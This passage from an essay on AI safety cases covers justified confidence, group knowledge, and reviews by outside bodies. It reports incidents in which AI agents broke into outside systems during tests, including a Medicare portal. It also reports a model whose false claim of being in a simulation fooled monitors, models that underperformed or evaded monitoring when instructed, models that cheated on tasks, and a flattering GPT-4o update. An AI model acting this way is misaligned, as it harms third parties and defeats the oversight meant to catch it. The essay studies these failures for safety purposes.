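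They then asked how sure the developer would have to be of each element to be 95 per cent sure of the whole. If it is equally sure of all seven, the answer is about 99.3 per cent by either method (1 − 0.05/7, or the seventh root of 0.95). They doubted that anyone could justify so much confidence in a claim such as "executives will shut the system down within a day". The seven elements were also only a small part of the full case. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of each of 50 independent premises should be only 61 per cent sure that all of them are true.

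These methods can be too pessimistic. If the same well-funded team handles detection, revision and shutdown, the three claims may be true or false together. If each is 90 per cent likely, the chance that all three are true is 73 per cent if they are independent, 90 per cent if they are always all true or all false, and 70 per cent at worst. Multiplying by habit may also penalise careful work, because a developer that states 20 assumptions will get a lower total than one that leaves them unstated. Dividing the claims more finely therefore makes approval harder, whereas it makes approval easier when assessors vote on each premise. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to raise the result by hand when an argument proceeds in smaller, better-justified steps. This is reasonable, but it also gives developers a way to change a result they dislike.

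### When separate arguments help

Adding premises lowers confidence in a conclusion that needs all of them, but adding arguments can raise it if each would be enough on its own. Suppose a developer has an inability argument and a control argument for the same claim, each with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 per cent.

The errors are seldom fully independent. A model good enough at deception might fool both the testers who measured its abilities and the monitors meant to contain it. If there is a 3 per cent chance of such a shared failure, and each argument is still wrong 10 per cent of the time overall, the chance that both are wrong is about 3.5 per cent. The shared failure accounts for 3 of those 3.5 percentage points, so making each argument a little better on its own would hardly help.

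OpenAI found some evidence of such a link in Astra. When OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform in tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past internal monitors on sabotage tasks. This doesn't show that Astra would do the same without being told to. But a developer citing both Astra's test scores and the monitoring of its reasoning couldn't treat them as independent evidence.

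### Whether any developer could show that existential risk is very low

Some AI safety researchers doubt that companies will be able to write convincing safety cases for the most dangerous systems. Their argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive work. It takes 0.25 per cent as a roughly acceptable chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe over its whole lifetime. Suppose that everything researchers learn about scheming turns out to be encouraging, which the argument considers only about 15 per cent likely. Even then, the chance that the model is scheming might still be about 3 per cent. To get from 3 per cent to 0.25 per cent, the developer would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 13 to 1. (The exact figure is 12.3.)

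Control measures might close the gap. But according to the argument, there is about a 40 per cent chance that a developer could not reduce risk tenfold while staying competitive, and the developer would also have to protect the model's weights against the world's most capable governments. The argument's conclusion is that leading companies have less than a 20 per cent chance of producing such safety cases if they build these systems within four years.

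The required ratio depends heavily on the starting point and the target.

| Chance of scheming after the first evidence | Acceptable chance | Further likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.25% | 12 |
| 1% | 0.25% | 4 |
| 10% | 0.25% | 44 |
| 3% | 1% | 3 |
| 3% | 0.125% | 25 |

Reasonable people could defend any of these rows. By the argument's own account, estimates of scheming depend heavily on the prior, and a limit of 1 per cent might be acceptable. The last row may be the most realistic for someone who accepts the 0.25 per cent limit, because scheming can account for only part of that limit if thieves or corrupt insiders could also use the model to cause a catastrophe.

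The argument also moves from the chance that the model is scheming, which is 3 per cent, to the chance of a catastrophe, which is 0.25 per cent. A scheming model might try nothing, or fail. If a quarter of scheming models would cause a catastrophe, the chance of one is 0.75 per cent, and the developer needs only a further factor of three. Control measures reduce the chance of catastrophe without providing any evidence about whether the model is scheming, so a developer can combine them with evidence against scheming. Evidence with a ratio of 3 to 1 would bring the chance of scheming to about 1 per cent, and safeguards that stopped four out of five scheming models would then bring the chance of catastrophe to about 0.2 per cent.

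Models' ability to recognise tests makes the argument stronger. A likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the chance that a scheming model passes, so to reach 13 to 1 with a single test, the developer needs one that scheming models pass less than 8 per cent of the time. A scheming model has good reason to behave well when it suspects a test, and on some evaluations models already mention tests in most cases. The argument is therefore persuasive against a safety case that relies on behavioural tests alone, but less so against one that also relies on strong safeguards, because nobody knows how much those will achieve and the argument's estimates for them are guesses.

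### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecast. A forecaster whose predictions of sunshine have been wrong one time in 20 can say she is 95 per cent confident that it will be sunny tomorrow. But nobody has a comparable record of how often safety cases about catastrophes have been wrong.

Safety engineers are sceptical too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and only one a positive view. They also cite Graydon and Holloway's finding that some of the proposed methods can give implausible results, and that their proponents usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them. Bloomfield and Rushby think their own method avoids the worst problems because assessors use it only on arguments they have already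 judged sound. But they advise using the numbers mainly to compare arguments and find weak points, and mainly for less critical systems. This limits the method's value to AI developers, who most need a reliable figure when the stakes are highest.

Developers could start to build the missing record by asking assessors for predictions that can be checked within weeks, such as whether a second team will raise M's score by more than five points, or whether anyone will defeat a new safeguard within a month. If events that an assessor gives a 5 per cent chance happen 20 per cent of the time, the company should trust her less when she puts the chance of a missed attack route at 4 per cent. A good record wouldn't prove that she can judge one-in-a-million risks, but a bad one would be a strong reason to doubt it.

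Assurance 2.0 also has a standard that doesn't require a number. The people responsible should consider the objections so thoroughly that they "are confident no credible doubts remain that could change the decision". Under this standard, a developer can't include a specific objection in an overall confidence figure and leave it unanswered. If an engineer reports that the executive who must order a shutdown missed the drill, the developer can't just assign her report a 2 per cent doubt. It has to address her objection, for example by running the drill again.

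But someone has to decide which doubts are credible, which is hard without something like a probability. A 1 per cent chance of failure is hardly worth discussing for a spam filter, but it should stop a release if the failure is M helping somebody to start a pandemic. A board that dismisses small doubts one at a time may also overlook that they add up to a large one.

The two standards therefore work better together. A developer should first answer every specific objection it can, then use rough probabilities to check whether the remaining doubts are too large in total. Where possible, it should state the tolerable risk in the claim itself, as in the hospital example. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this when the aim is to establish a probability, because the developer then has to justify the figure using details of the system instead of applying a general formula to the finished argument.

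Neither standard covers doubts that nobody has raised. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a developer that refutes a defeater should only return to its earlier confidence or become more confident than before. The likelihood ratio suggests that the answer depends on how thoroughly critics searched for flaws. Refuting a defeater removes a reason for doubt, which by itself only restores the earlier confidence. But if capable critics spent months looking for a fatal flaw, and would probably have found one if it existed, their failure to find one is new evidence that the case is sound, whereas a failed search lasting only an afternoon is almost no evidence.

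## How evidence and doubt must travel inside the developer

An assessor can weigh only the doubts she hears about. Suppose she estimates a 2 per cent chance that M can do one of the five hacking tasks, but an engineer has watched M do it and told nobody. Her estimate may be reasonable given what she knows. It is harder to say whether the company is justified in publishing "We believe M is safe", because that depends on whether the engineer's evidence counts as the company's.

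### Lackey's account of justified group belief

Lackey's two conditions for group belief do not require the belief to be a good one. Simion (2022), in *Review of ‘The Epistemology of Groups’*, quotes her further account of when a group's belief is justified. A group justifiably believes that p if and only if:

1. a significant percentage of its operative members justifiably believe that p, and the bases of their beliefs are coherent when added together, and
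2. full disclosure of the relevant evidence, followed by rational deliberation, would bring out nothing that leaves p insufficiently probable.

The members must deliberate as their individual and group duties require, so the second condition also covers evidence they should have had, and a board cannot protect its belief by never asking for the test results.

Lackey supports the account with two cases about 100 museum guards. In one, every guard justifiably believes that a colleague is planning to steal a painting. Guards 1 to 20 think only Albert is planning it, guards 21 to 40 think only Bernard is, and so on. Lackey thinks the group is not justified in believing that one of them is planning the theft, because the guards' reasons contradict each other.

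Writing in The Philosophers' Magazine, she uses a prison to show what goes wrong if we ignore the contradiction. Ninety-nine guards know that only Alan, Bart or Chris could be planning an escape. A third of the guards have good reason to suspect only Alan, a third only Bart and a third only Chris. All 99 believe that somebody is planning an escape, but for each inmate, 66 believe that he isn't. If the group's justified beliefs are those of the majority, the group justifiably believes both that somebody is planning an escape and that nobody is.

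The other museum case matters more to an AI developer. Each guard has good reason to believe that a man stole the painting, and this time the reasons fit together. But for every reason, some other guard knows a fact that undermines it. For example, 20 guards might have heard a man's voice in the gallery, while one guard knows that it came from a radio. Each guard is reasonable, but if they all talked, they would have no good reason left to believe that a man was the thief. Lackey thinks the group's belief is unjustified.

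A release board can easily trust capability tests when an engineer at the company knows that the scoring program was broken the week they were run. The board members were not careless with the evidence they had, but the company still isn't justified in claiming that its model is safe.

Lackey argues that groups cannot pick and choose their evidence, so the company could not simply decide that what the engineer knows is not part of its official evidence. Her example is again the tobacco company. If a group's evidence were whatever its members jointly accepted, the tobacco company could refuse to accept what they all know about cancer, and it would then have no reason to put warnings on its packets. A few small, properly run studies in which nobody happened to fall ill could even justify it in believing that smoking is harmless.

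Simion thinks some groups can legitimately exclude evidence, including juries, because rules of evidence are part of what makes them juries. A developer can't use the same defence if its safety framework leaves out an alarming demonstration, because the developer wrote the framework itself.

### Whose evidence counts

Lackey's second condition makes the company's justification depend on everything that any member knows. A critic of her account questions this. One could defend the condition by treating a group's evidence as the sum of its members' evidence, but that has odd results. If a lecturer has signed a contract with another university and told nobody, the contract is part of her evidence but hardly part of her department's. And if one member's evidence includes p and another's includes not-p, the group's evidence would contradict itself. Lackey herself rejects the corresponding view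 about knowledge, that a group knows whatever any of its members knows.

She might say instead that a group's belief can be no better than the combined evidence of the people it comes from. The critic replies that her own work on testimony counts against this. In one of her examples, a creationist teaches evolution accurately without believing it. The pupils still learn that it is true, so a belief can be better founded than that of the person who passed it on. The critic suggests treating members as witnesses who testify to the group. The group's belief is then justified if most of the witnesses are reliable, the group is good at judging what they tell it, and it has no reason of its own for doubt.

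The two views differ over an employee who sees M misbehave and hides it because she is about to join a rival. On Lackey's account, her secret can make the company's belief unjustified. On the testimony view, the company may be justified, since it asked her and had good reason to trust her. The testimony view seems a fairer basis for blame. But the company's being justified does not help anyone M later harms, and the view does not excuse a company that never asked. A company with no way of hearing from its testers is a bad judge of testimony, so its belief is unjustified on either view.

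Simion also doubts that the operative members deserve so much weight. She imagines a country, Darmania, where nearly everyone knows that witches don't exist, but the king and his three ministers believe in them without any evidence. She thinks it would be right to say that Darmanians know there are no witches and that only their leaders think otherwise. If 390 of a developer's staff knew that M was dangerous and the ten board members didn't, many people would say that the company knew.

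### Knowing what no member knows

In *When is There a Group that Knows?*, Bird asks when a collection of people becomes more than the sum of its members, and when such a group knows something. His answer is very different from Lackey's. According to Povich's summary in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, a group knows a true statement if its relevant members can access it and the group produces statements, has ways of filtering out false ones, and uses the results in acting or in further inquiry.

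Bird illustrates this with two scientists. Dr Q makes a discovery, tells nobody and dies with her results hidden away, so the scientific community never knows it. Dr N publishes her discovery in a reputable journal, and after her death everybody forgets it. Bird holds that the scientific community still knows it, because any scientist could look it up.

Lackey objects that someone who knows a thing can rationally act on it, and that a group can act only through its members. If every scientist has forgotten Dr N's result, the community could act correctly on the matter only by luck. Povich replies that the community would be acting on its knowledge if the publication itself influenced the decision. He imagines an automated system that checks old papers for statistical quality and passes the good ones to a second system, which recommends developing a drug. A member then clicks "approve" without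 having heard of Dr N. Simion defends Bird with Edwin Hutchins's example of a ship's crew. Each sailor tracks one landmark and enters its position into a system that works out the ship's course. The crew knows that the ship is heading north at 12 miles per hour, though no single sailor does.

Lackey also asks what happens if most scientists come to believe the opposite of Dr N's result. This seems to destroy the community's knowledge, and she finds it arbitrary that members' beliefs could destroy such knowledge but not create it. Povich answers that the published result may instead undermine the scientists' belief, since the community could have consulted that result, much as a person can consult her memory.

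Kallestrup (2022), in *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited*, takes a position between the two, arguing that some of a group's knowledge goes beyond what its members know, but all of it depends on the members and the relations between them. He describes a group as a set of linked roles. In a squash club, for example, the treasurer prepares the budget, and the chairperson approves it and then tells the secretary to spend the money.

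A developer's incident database contains many results like Dr N's. If everybody has forgotten a verified report in the database of M doing X, then on Bird's account the developer may still know that M does X, which would make its statement "we know of no evidence that M does X" false. That seems a good result, because it removes the reward for forgetting. But a forgotten report doesn't make anyone safer. The ship reaches port because the sailors' bearings are used in the calculation, and likewise a developer that wants credit for what its staff have found must show that it uses those findings in its decisions.

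### Five working conditions

These accounts differ on what groups know, but they support much the same list of things a developer should do before saying it believes its model is safe.

A developer must search for evidence of problems, because Lackey's second condition covers evidence that the members should have had. If it has not looked where a problem would show up, it cannot rely on having found nothing. How hard it must look depends on how much harm a problem could do. It doesn't need to read every log of a spam filter, but if it lets a model practise cyberattacks, it should find out whether the attacks stay inside the test.

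Findings should reach the people who decide through a reporting channel between roles, as in Kallestrup's squash club, so that the channel still exists when somebody leaves. It should also be possible to bypass any manager whom the finding would embarrass. Information has to travel in the other direction too, because the engineer who knows about the broken scoring program may not know that the safety case relies on it. The developer could send everyone who worked on M a list of the safety case's premises and ask whether they know anything against them, a question that would have revealed the radio in the museum example.

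People who raise doubts need protection. If nobody has filed a report for three months, either nothing has gone wrong or the staff have learned not to report problems. At a minimum, nobody should be penalized for an honest false alarm, and every report should get a reply. People who made a mistake need the same protection as those who noticed it, since they often know the most about it.

The people who test the model should not gain from its release. Lackey requires the members' own beliefs to be justified, and someone whose bonus depends on the launch is likely to judge the evidence too favorably. The developer should separate the testers' pay and management from the product team's. It should still let the two groups talk to each other, because the engineers who built a system often know best where it might fail.

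Finally, the developer needs dated records of what each person reported, who received the report and what the recipient did about it. Dr N's result survives her because she published it. Records also let the company and its critics find out later whether a failure began with the search, the route or the judgement, which is hard to do from memory.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister whom the British government asked to investigate, concluded in his 2009 Nimrod Review that fuel had most probably touched a very hot pipe. This danger had been in the aircraft's design for decades.

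Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod that should have found the danger. According to Haddon-Cave, those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a way to document this. When BAE Systems presented its work as finished in 2004, it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified", and it did not make this clear to the ministry's team. That November, a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod. This was a warning about the kind of pipe involved in the danger, but nobody reconsidered the safety case in response.

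BAE Systems therefore had evidence that its analysis was incomplete and did not properly pass it on. But the assumption that the aircraft was safe did more damage, because it led people to discount such evidence before they saw it. Thirty years of flying is evidence about an aircraft and belongs in the argument, where someone can ask whether the design, the equipment or the way crews use the aircraft has changed. But if those writing the safety case treat that record as proof that the aircraft is safe, every open hazard looks to them like unfinished paperwork. An AI developer would repeat the mistake if it took its earlier models' record as a reason not to look closely at a new one.

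### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including bad plans and angry impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published a detailed account of the failure on 2 May.

By that account, OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time but had no release test for it, so it had to weigh favourable numbers against the testers' vague unease. It went with the numbers, which it later called the wrong decision.

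The testers' remarks reached the people at OpenAI who made the decision, but they mistakenly gave more weight to the user trial and the standard tests. Users tend to like flattery, so a flattering model would probably do at least as well as an honest one in a trial of what users like. In the terms of the last section, the trial had a likelihood ratio of about 1 or worse on this question, so it gave no reason to dismiss the testers' doubts. The standard tests did not measure flattery. OpenAI had discussed this risk and should have tested for it.

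OpenAI said afterwards that it would give more weight to hands-on testing and would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch, even without a clear measurement. That should help, as long as someone asks the testers what they mean when they say a model seems "off". A tester asked to spend two more days investigating her unease may find ten conversations in which the model praised a terrible idea, and a board can judge those much more easily than a feeling.

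### Anthropic's undetected breaches

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed.

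The earliest of these incidents happened in April. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July, Anthropic began to review its records and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By 24 July it had found all three incidents among 141,006 test runs, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

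Anthropic had the transcripts but lacked the evidence until July. On Bird's account, it did not know of the breaches either, because a transcript nobody has examined is not yet a finding. But Lackey's second condition counts evidence people should have had, and Anthropic conceded that live monitoring and a more thorough review of the transcripts could have revealed the problem sooner. The news spread quickly after somebody examined the transcripts.

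In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in September. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, whose sabotage risk the company had rated "very low but not negligible" in February. Anthropic has found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model pursued goals beyond its task, so the transcript would not have refuted the company's claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals. But it would have shown that a model could attack outsiders without anyone at the company noticing, which bears on how far a reader should trust the company's monitoring.

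Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the four known incidents again but no others as serious. Finding all four is some evidence that the search works, but the sample is small. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴).

An automated search can also be misled by what it reads. Anthropic tested new monitors that look through a model's reasoning for sabotage and extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. Other monitors, designed to block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.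 A developer that depends on one kind of automated reader should therefore add another that fails in different ways, and have people read a random sample of what both have passed.

Anthropic made a similar mistake. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because Claude had said it thought its targets were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. In later experiments, its researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that the systems were real. The model was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

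Willison (2026) notes that on 5 August OpenAI disclosed a similar incident with the same testing partner, in which a fictional target shared its name with a real website. One of Anthropic's incidents began with the same coincidence. When a developer finds a fault in an outside test, it should tell the testing partner at once, since the partner's tests for other clients may have the same fault.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

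OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). When it reviewed its records afterwards, it found further incidents, including one involving Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare,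 at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

Measuring two intervals separately, from the event to its discovery and from discovery to notification, helps to show where a company failed.

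| Incident | Happened | The developer found it | It notified those affected | Time to find | Time to notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 24 July | 27 July | Up to three or four months | 3 days |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | By 9 September | About seven months | A few weeks at most |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |

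A developer that takes a long time to find an incident probably searched poorly. If it finds the incident but is slow to report it, that suggests it has a poor route for passing on evidence or that someone decided to wait. OpenAI didn't have the evidence about Medicare until August, and then held it for about a month without passing it on.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, and said the company had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) adds that OpenAI has since introduced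 immediate notification and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

A developer can sensibly wait for more facts before explaining a breach, but it shouldn't wait for them before warning people. The operator of a portal can close a hole without knowing why somebody's agent found it. Anthropic's July post warned people within days but explained too much, and the company had to withdraw part of the explanation. A developer could avoid both late warnings and premature explanations by reporting at once that a breach happened and marking its cause as unknown.

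The delay matters for safety claims as well as for Medicare. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a week before it emailed Services Australia, so customers were reading its assurances about Astra before the portal's owner knew of the breach. Anyone who signed those assurances should have known about the breach, because it showed how an OpenAI agent could behave without safeguards and how long the company could take to notice. It does not refute the assurances, since the agent involved lacked the safeguards they describe.

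Searching thoroughly for past incidents is expensive. According to Information Age, OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data, and it has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Monitoring the agents as they ran could have made most of this work much cheaper. At the same inquiry, Anthropic said it was not aware of any incidents involving Australian government websites. How much that should reassure Australians depends on how well Anthropic searched.

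### The hindsight objection

All four stories are easy to tell now because we know how they ended. Before the Nimrod caught fire, its fuel pipes were one hazard in a long list. Before users complained about GPT-4o, "slightly off" was a remark testers may make about many updates that turn out fine. A company that stopped for every such remark would never release anything, and critics could find an ignored warning after any failure.

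The objection is right that a signal can look much clearer afterwards than it was, but a signal need not be clear to deserve a response. Suppose 5 per cent of a developer's updates have a serious fault. Testers express unease about 60 per cent of the faulty updates and 15 per cent of the sound ones. If they are uneasy about a particular update, the chance that it is faulty is

(0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.15) ≈ 17 per cent.

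The update is still probably fine, and the board would be reasonable to think so. But the chance of a serious fault has more than tripled, which easily justifies a few more days of testing. If the board ignored the testers, it would be fair to criticize it for not checking, even if the update turned out well.

The objection is also much weaker in some of these cases than in others. It is strongest for GPT-4o, where the signal was a feeling, though OpenAI could have seen in advance that a trial of what users like would not detect flattery. It hardly applies to Anthropic, which told its models that they had no internet access. Somebody could have checked beforehand whether that was true, without having to pick out a faint signal among many. The objection does not apply at all to OpenAI's month of silence about Medicare, because by then the security team had recorded the breach. It is also weak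 for the Nimrod, because BAE Systems had itself marked the hazards as open.

Hindsight can also make a company's safeguards look better than they are. Anthropic reports that its new monitors would have caught most of the earlier incidents, but it already knew about those incidents when it built or chose the monitors. They may do worse on a kind of incident that nobody has imagined yet.

Developers can reduce the problem by recording every doubt when someone raises it, including those that prove unfounded. After 50 releases, they would know how often "slightly off" had pointed to a real fault, and would no longer have to invent figures like those above. They can also test how quickly a warning reaches the board without waiting for a disaster. Someone outside the release team could give a junior tester a realistic but fictitious finding that would block a launch, ask her to report it in the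 usual way, and count the days until it arrives there.

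## What independent review adds

Even if every doubt reaches the people who write a safety case, they may weigh those doubts badly. They usually expect the model to be safe, and their company earns money from releasing it. A sceptical colleague can challenge their expectations, but she works for the same company and may own shares in it. Developers have therefore begun to ask outsiders to review their work.

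### Leveson's objection to safety cases

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks and to judge it too favorably. An engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to say so, and in a complicated system she will find some. Leveson would instead have her look for ways the system could cause an accident. If the engineer writing a safety case would have found ten reassuring results whether or not model M was dangerous, those results together have a likelihood ratio of about 1, and readers learn almost nothing from them about whether M is safe.

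*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms echo those of Haddon-Cave, who called the Nimrod safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Hobbs is more pessimistic in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), saying researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the fault lies in how people write them and can be corrected. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the criticisms, such as the claim that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but they concede that confirmation bias is a credible worry. In a review of Leveson's paper, Peter Wilkinson disputed her claim that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Contextualizing & Confirmation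 Bias*, a 2014 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, reports no systematic bias among the assessors the writer knows. He adds that some companies present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation certifiers and to safety-case assessors.

His observation is about assessors, though, while Leveson's objection applies mainly to the people who write safety cases. A developer can do a lot to address that objection itself, for example by setting its criteria before testing and paying some of its staff to attack the argument. But those staff still work for the developer, so the defenders' reply is much stronger when someone with different interests also reads the case.

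### METR's review of the 2025 pilot report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is one of the most detailed accounts of an independent review. Anthropic sent a small METR team a draft of the risk report on 20 August 2025. The team also got a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy. It could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and talk to Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, which had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.

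METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability or seen it underperform on purpose during training. To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR completed only one interview before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

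The most useful result came from a question about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. METR's request for details led the company to investigate further, and it found that the pressure may not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. METR's account gives no reason to think that anyone at Anthropic was lying. The correction matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. Reasoning that shows no bad intentions would then be poor evidence that the model has none.

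Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, which covered technical details such as how Anthropic filters training data. METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed in the public version that it had shared with METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute" behind Opus 4 (roughly, how much more training the model had received). METR could not directly verify the estimate.

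METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, and that each of the nine routes to it in Anthropic's report added little to that risk. It only "mostly" agreed with two of the report's three general claims, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR thought the model might reason about misaligned goals by something like instinct, without writing anything down, and might recognise tests in the same way. It still considered this unlikely, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm.

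An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic revised its report in response.

### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the report on Opus 4.6, which METR received on 11 February 2026. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and sent it a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March, and its changes let METR drop two significant issues and six minor ones. One significant issue was METR's objection that Anthropic looked for the origins of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and receives rewards, although such goals could also arise in other stages of training. The other was its request that Anthropic state in testable terms what abilities sabotage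 requires.

METR published reviews of both versions. In its announcement, METR (2026) recommended the review of the February version, because that was the version it originally received. This is good advice, because a reader who sees only the review of the revised version learns how good the report became with METR's help, and may expect the same quality from a report that no outsider has read.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, with two main reservations. First, it doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because the model may have recognised them as tests and because they had missed some minor misbehaviour. While measuring the models' abilities, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though it had not searched for cheating in exactly the same way for both models. METR was therefore "uncertain"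 about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals. Its second reservation was that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities and relied mainly on its staff survey.

Although METR doubted a claim that supports the conclusion, it accepted the conclusion partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. METR wrote that it would have been less confident without that evidence. Nobody has such evidence on the day of release, so METR's agreement in March doesn't show that the February report was enough to justify releasing the model.

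METR softened some of its objections because of information that readers can't see. It had worried that training tasks might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic privately described an automated scan of the tasks and a basic human check of the 4 per cent on which the scan had failed, and METR then downgraded the issue from significant to minor. Anthropic separately told METR about faults in a test of covert sabotage, which meant that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at it than the company had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at sabotage, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

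The public report had five redactions. METR thought they were justified overall, though it would have published part of one passage. METR also reworded one minor point to reveal less about the model's training. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, and METR hopes to limit developers to redactions in future.

### How often safety research cites outside checks

Outside checks may be rare in published safety research as well. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for five good practices in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an outside check of its main claim, such as an audit, red-team attack or replication by other researchers. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is 0 to 27.8 per cent.

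The evidence is too weak to support Navaie's conclusion that independent verification cannot be common in the field, since the interval allows for it in one paper in four. Navaie also coded the papers alone while proposing stricter norms, so the pilot is open to confirmation bias. A new paper can't cite a replication that nobody has had time to attempt, although its authors could have arranged an outside audit before publishing. Navaie calls the results indicative and has registered a larger study, with at least 30 papers and a second coder.

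Navaie's paper proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification, and four levels of disclosure to reconcile openness with the need to keep dangerous or commercially confidential material secret. If the only options were full publication and secrecy, a developer could cite danger or commercial confidentiality to hide an awkward result completely. Anthropic's dealings with METR show that intermediate levels of disclosure are possible. Anthropic marked each redaction and gave a reason for it, and METR read the missing passage and said publicly whether the redaction was fair. METR also used some private answers that it could not repeat. The more a claim depends on such answers, the more readers have to trust the reviewer. The code is meant to make claims easier to audit, and following it would not certify that any system is safe.

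### What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer can work for a separate organisation and still depend on the developer. Her independence depends on who chooses her, who pays her, what she can see and whether she can publish her findings. The usefulness of her review also depends on how much her verdict influences decisions about the model.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that M's safety case contains a fatal flaw, and that reviewers always approve a sound case. If a reviewer has enough access to find 70 per cent of fatal flaws, her approval lowers the chance of one to 3.2 per cent. If her access is so limited that she would find only 20 per cent, her approval lowers it only to 8.2 per cent.

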